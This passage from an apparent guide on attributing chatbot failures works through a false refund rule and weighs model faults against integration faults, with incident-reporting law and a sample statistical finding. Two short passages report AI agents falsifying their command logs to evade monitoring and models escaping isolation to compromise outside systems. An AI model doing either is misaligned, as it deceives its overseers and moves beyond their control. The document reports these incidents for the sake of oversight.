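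| Context rules | Retrieval design, documents, input limit and summaries | That the policy reached the model intact |
| Settings | Temperature, seed and reasoning effort as applied | That two products ran under the same conditions |
| Retries | Retry and stopping rules, with rejected replies | How often the model fails before the harness intervenes |
| Approval points | Drafts before and after human review | How often the product fails before review |
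| Changes | Dated changes to the model, service and integration | Which change came before the failure |

Without the complete input, an analyst usually can't tell a model fault from an integration fault. If the model version is missing, a replay may test different weights, and if the host is missing, the analyst can't rule out a fault in the model service. Missing approval records distort failure rates but seldom change the finding about which component produced the false rule. The prompt's source matters only for the claim that companies share it, so an analyst without it can still show that the airline's prompt caused the airline's failure.

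A complete log can also be wrong. Gertler and colleagues describe an investigation of OpenAI agents that had spread techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. Investigators found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An analyst wouldn't expect this from a refund chatbot, but if an agent can run code, the analyst should compare its log with a record that the agent can't edit.

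### What the law makes companies disclose

An analyst can't rely on current law to supply this list. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents. The final version of the EU's voluntary code of practice describes one accepted way to comply, but providers may choose another.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a provider that follows the code must report the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement and a root cause analysis. The analysis describes the model's outputs and the factors behind them, including the inputs used. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The root cause analysis isn't required until the final report, which is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Providers must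 keep the documentation for at least five years.

If model A's provider had to report the refund failures, "the inputs used" might include the false sentence in template K. But the provider would have to report only what it knows, and the report would go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A journalist might never see it. A false refund rule would also rarely cause enough harm to count as a serious incident.

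Article 73 of the Act applies to high-risk AI systems, not models. The system's provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that a causal link to the system exists or is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident (SpringLex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, 2024). The link is to the whole system, so a provider may have to report before it knows which part failed. If the airline built its own chatbot, it would be the system's provider under the Act, even though someone else trained the model.

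The 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product legislation, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 73's reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it should follow those dates. The sensitive uses include biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An ordinary refund chatbot probably won't qualify as high-risk.

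California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, a category aimed at catastrophic risks, deaths and injuries. The law doesn't require this of companies that only build products with those models.

None of these rules requires a deployer to publicly name its orchestration framework or say where it copied its prompt. Gertler and colleagues also looked at laws in Colorado and South Korea and found no requirement for a common harness record. The closest duty they describe is in the EU, where the documentation for a high-risk system must explain how its components are integrated. An authority could learn from that documentation which framework the system uses.

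The amended Act, published on EUR-Lex, also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and components to agree in writing what information the provider needs. Suppliers that publicly release tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. This exemption would normally cover open-source orchestration frameworks. A prompt copied from a web page may have no supplier to make an agreement with. An outside analyst will therefore often depend on companies that are willing to share their records.

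### Five possible findings

Before choosing a finding, the analyst should check whether selective reporting or hard questions explain the whole pattern. If they don't, five findings are possible.

| Finding | Evidence needed | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same weights fail in separate integrations and on separate hosts, more often than comparable models do | The failures turn out to come from an input or service fault that those tests shared |
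| Model service | The same weights, input and settings fail on one host but not on another | The second host fails as often in a larger test |
| Shared integration | The failure follows the integration across models from different developers and is rare without it | The same models fail as often in other integrations |
| Combination | The extra failures need both a particular model and a particular integration | Either part produces them without the other |
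| Not separable | At least two of the explanations above still fit | A new test or record leaves only one |

If the model and the template can each produce the 60-day rule alone, the analyst should report two separate faults rather than a combination, because a combination is a fault that arises from their interaction.

A finding of "not separable" should also include the explanations that remain and the evidence that would separate them. An analyst can be very confident in this finding, for example when model A and template K always appear together.

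A report should give a confidence level for each claim rather than one for the whole report. In the financial advice example, the firm's incident report assigns high confidence to the provider's finding about training, medium confidence to the firm's own account of the deployment, and low confidence to the behaviour seen from outside. An analyst of the refund chatbots might be sure why the airline's chatbot failed but much less sure why the rail operator's did.

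### A sample finding

Suppose the airline gives the analyst its complete logs, while the rail operator and the concert-ticket seller provide only their prompts and model versions. The finding might read as follows:

> The cause is a combination of model A and template K. With K's sample answer in its prompt, model A sometimes tells customers that they can claim a full refund within 60 days, even when the airline's correct policy is also in the input. Three separately built chatbots gave this false rule, and all three use the same version of model A and have K's sample answer in their prompts. The analyst rebuilt the airline's chatbot and asked it 400 refund questions in each of four combinations. Model A with K gave the false rule 48 times (12%). The other three combinations, which used another template, another developer's model or both, each gave it eight times (2%). The extra failure rate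 from combining model A with K is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14. Deleting the sample answer from K reduced model A's failures to nine in 400. Restoring it and moving model A to a separately run host produced 46 failures in 400, so a fault in the original model service is unlikely. Confidence is high for the airline's chatbot, but moderate for the other two because the analyst had no logs of their failed conversations. Confidence is low that K is safe with other models, because the analyst tested only one. The finding would change to a shared integration fault if several other developers' models also failed about 12% of the time with K, or to a model fault if model A failed that often in several templates without a false sample answer. All three companies should delete the sample answer now, and model A's provider should investigate why the model sometimes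 follows a sample answer instead of the current policy.

A journalist who can see only the replies would have to write a much shorter finding. The three chatbots give the same false rule, and two of the companies say they use model A. A model fault, a service fault, a shared integration and a combination of these all remain possible. The complete input from one failed conversation would show whether it already contained the false rule when the model answered.

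The sample finding also doesn't show how general model A's weakness is. The analyst could put a different false answer, such as 45 days, into another common template. If model A repeated that answer too while comparable models followed the policy, K would be only one trigger for a weakness that many templates could expose.

### When most deployers use the integration that fails

Even a well-supported combination finding doesn't settle whether model A is defective. Suppose 80% of the products built on model A use template K, and each product answers the same number of questions. Model A would then give the false rule in 10% of replies across all its products (0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2%). The other model would give it in 2%, however many of its deployers used K.

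One view is that model A is defective because its provider could foresee this use. If the provider knows that most deployers use K, it can test the model with K before release. Deployers can't inspect the weights, and we know a model can handle the template because the other one does.

Some models seem to work better than others across different integrations. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview had high rates of valid completion in all four general-purpose harnesses they tested. Valid completion means that a run ended normally with a result that could be scored, whether or not it was correct. This is only indirect evidence about false refund rules, but it suggests that providers can reduce a model's dependence on one harness.

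EU law already uses foreseeability in a much narrower setting. The amended AI Act bans the sale of some systems that can create non-consensual intimate images, even if that isn't their intended purpose. The ban applies only if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design or capabilities and the system lacks adequate safeguards. This rule doesn't apply to refund chatbots or decide when a model is defective, but it shows that lawmakers sometimes hold a company responsible for foreseeable uses as well as intended ones.

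The opposing view is that model A works normally in other ordinary integrations, and K contains a false sentence that its author should have removed. Models are supposed to follow their prompts, so a provider can't guarantee good answers for every prompt a deployer might write. Defining a defect by popularity is also odd, because if K's share fell from 80% to 20%, model A's average failure rate would fall to 4% without any change to the weights.

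In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during internal evaluations and compromised outside systems. A preliminary test after the incident, described by Gertler and colleagues, gives this view some support. OpenAI found that a production harness and system prompt could cut a model's measured tendency to attack systems outside its task by a factor of more than 100, compared with the harness used for research evaluations. A model can therefore look dangerous in one integration and much safer in another. But the tendency remains in the weights, and a deployer without those protections could still encounter it.

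Both views depend on what counts as an ordinary integration. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tests whether AI agents follow banking conduct rules, uses five harnesses that cover a realistic range. One looks up all the relevant records before calling the model, and another lets the model choose each lookup. Of the other three, one makes the model search for the policy, one adds a long customer history, and one has a second instance of the model review each action. The study found that the harness changed how well a model complied and that the effect differed between models. If a model failed in only one of the five designs, its provider could reasonably cite the other four in its defence. Failure in four of the five would make that defence much weaker.

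The provider may also have written template K as part of its sample code. If so, it would be responsible for spreading the false sentence even if the weights were sound. But the fact that the provider wrote K wouldn't be evidence that training caused the failure.

Zhang and colleagues answer a related objection to the Harness Card, that separating the model from the harness is artificial because customers always use them together. They accept this as a description of deployed products, but argue that anyone comparing models still has to isolate the model's contribution. Similarly, a company choosing a product can reasonably reject model A with K because of its 12% failure rate, but an engineer repairing it needs to know that neither part alone causes the extra failures.

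The finding should therefore remain "combination" however many deployers use K. Whether to call the model defective as well should depend on how it handles other ordinary integrations and whether comparable models also fail on the same trigger. If model A repeats false sample answers in many templates and its rivals don't, the case for a model defect is strong. If the model fails only with K, correcting K is the better first response, and the provider should warn deployers once it knows about the problem. The version history of the provider's sample code could show whether the provider wrote the false sentence and how long the sentence stayed there.
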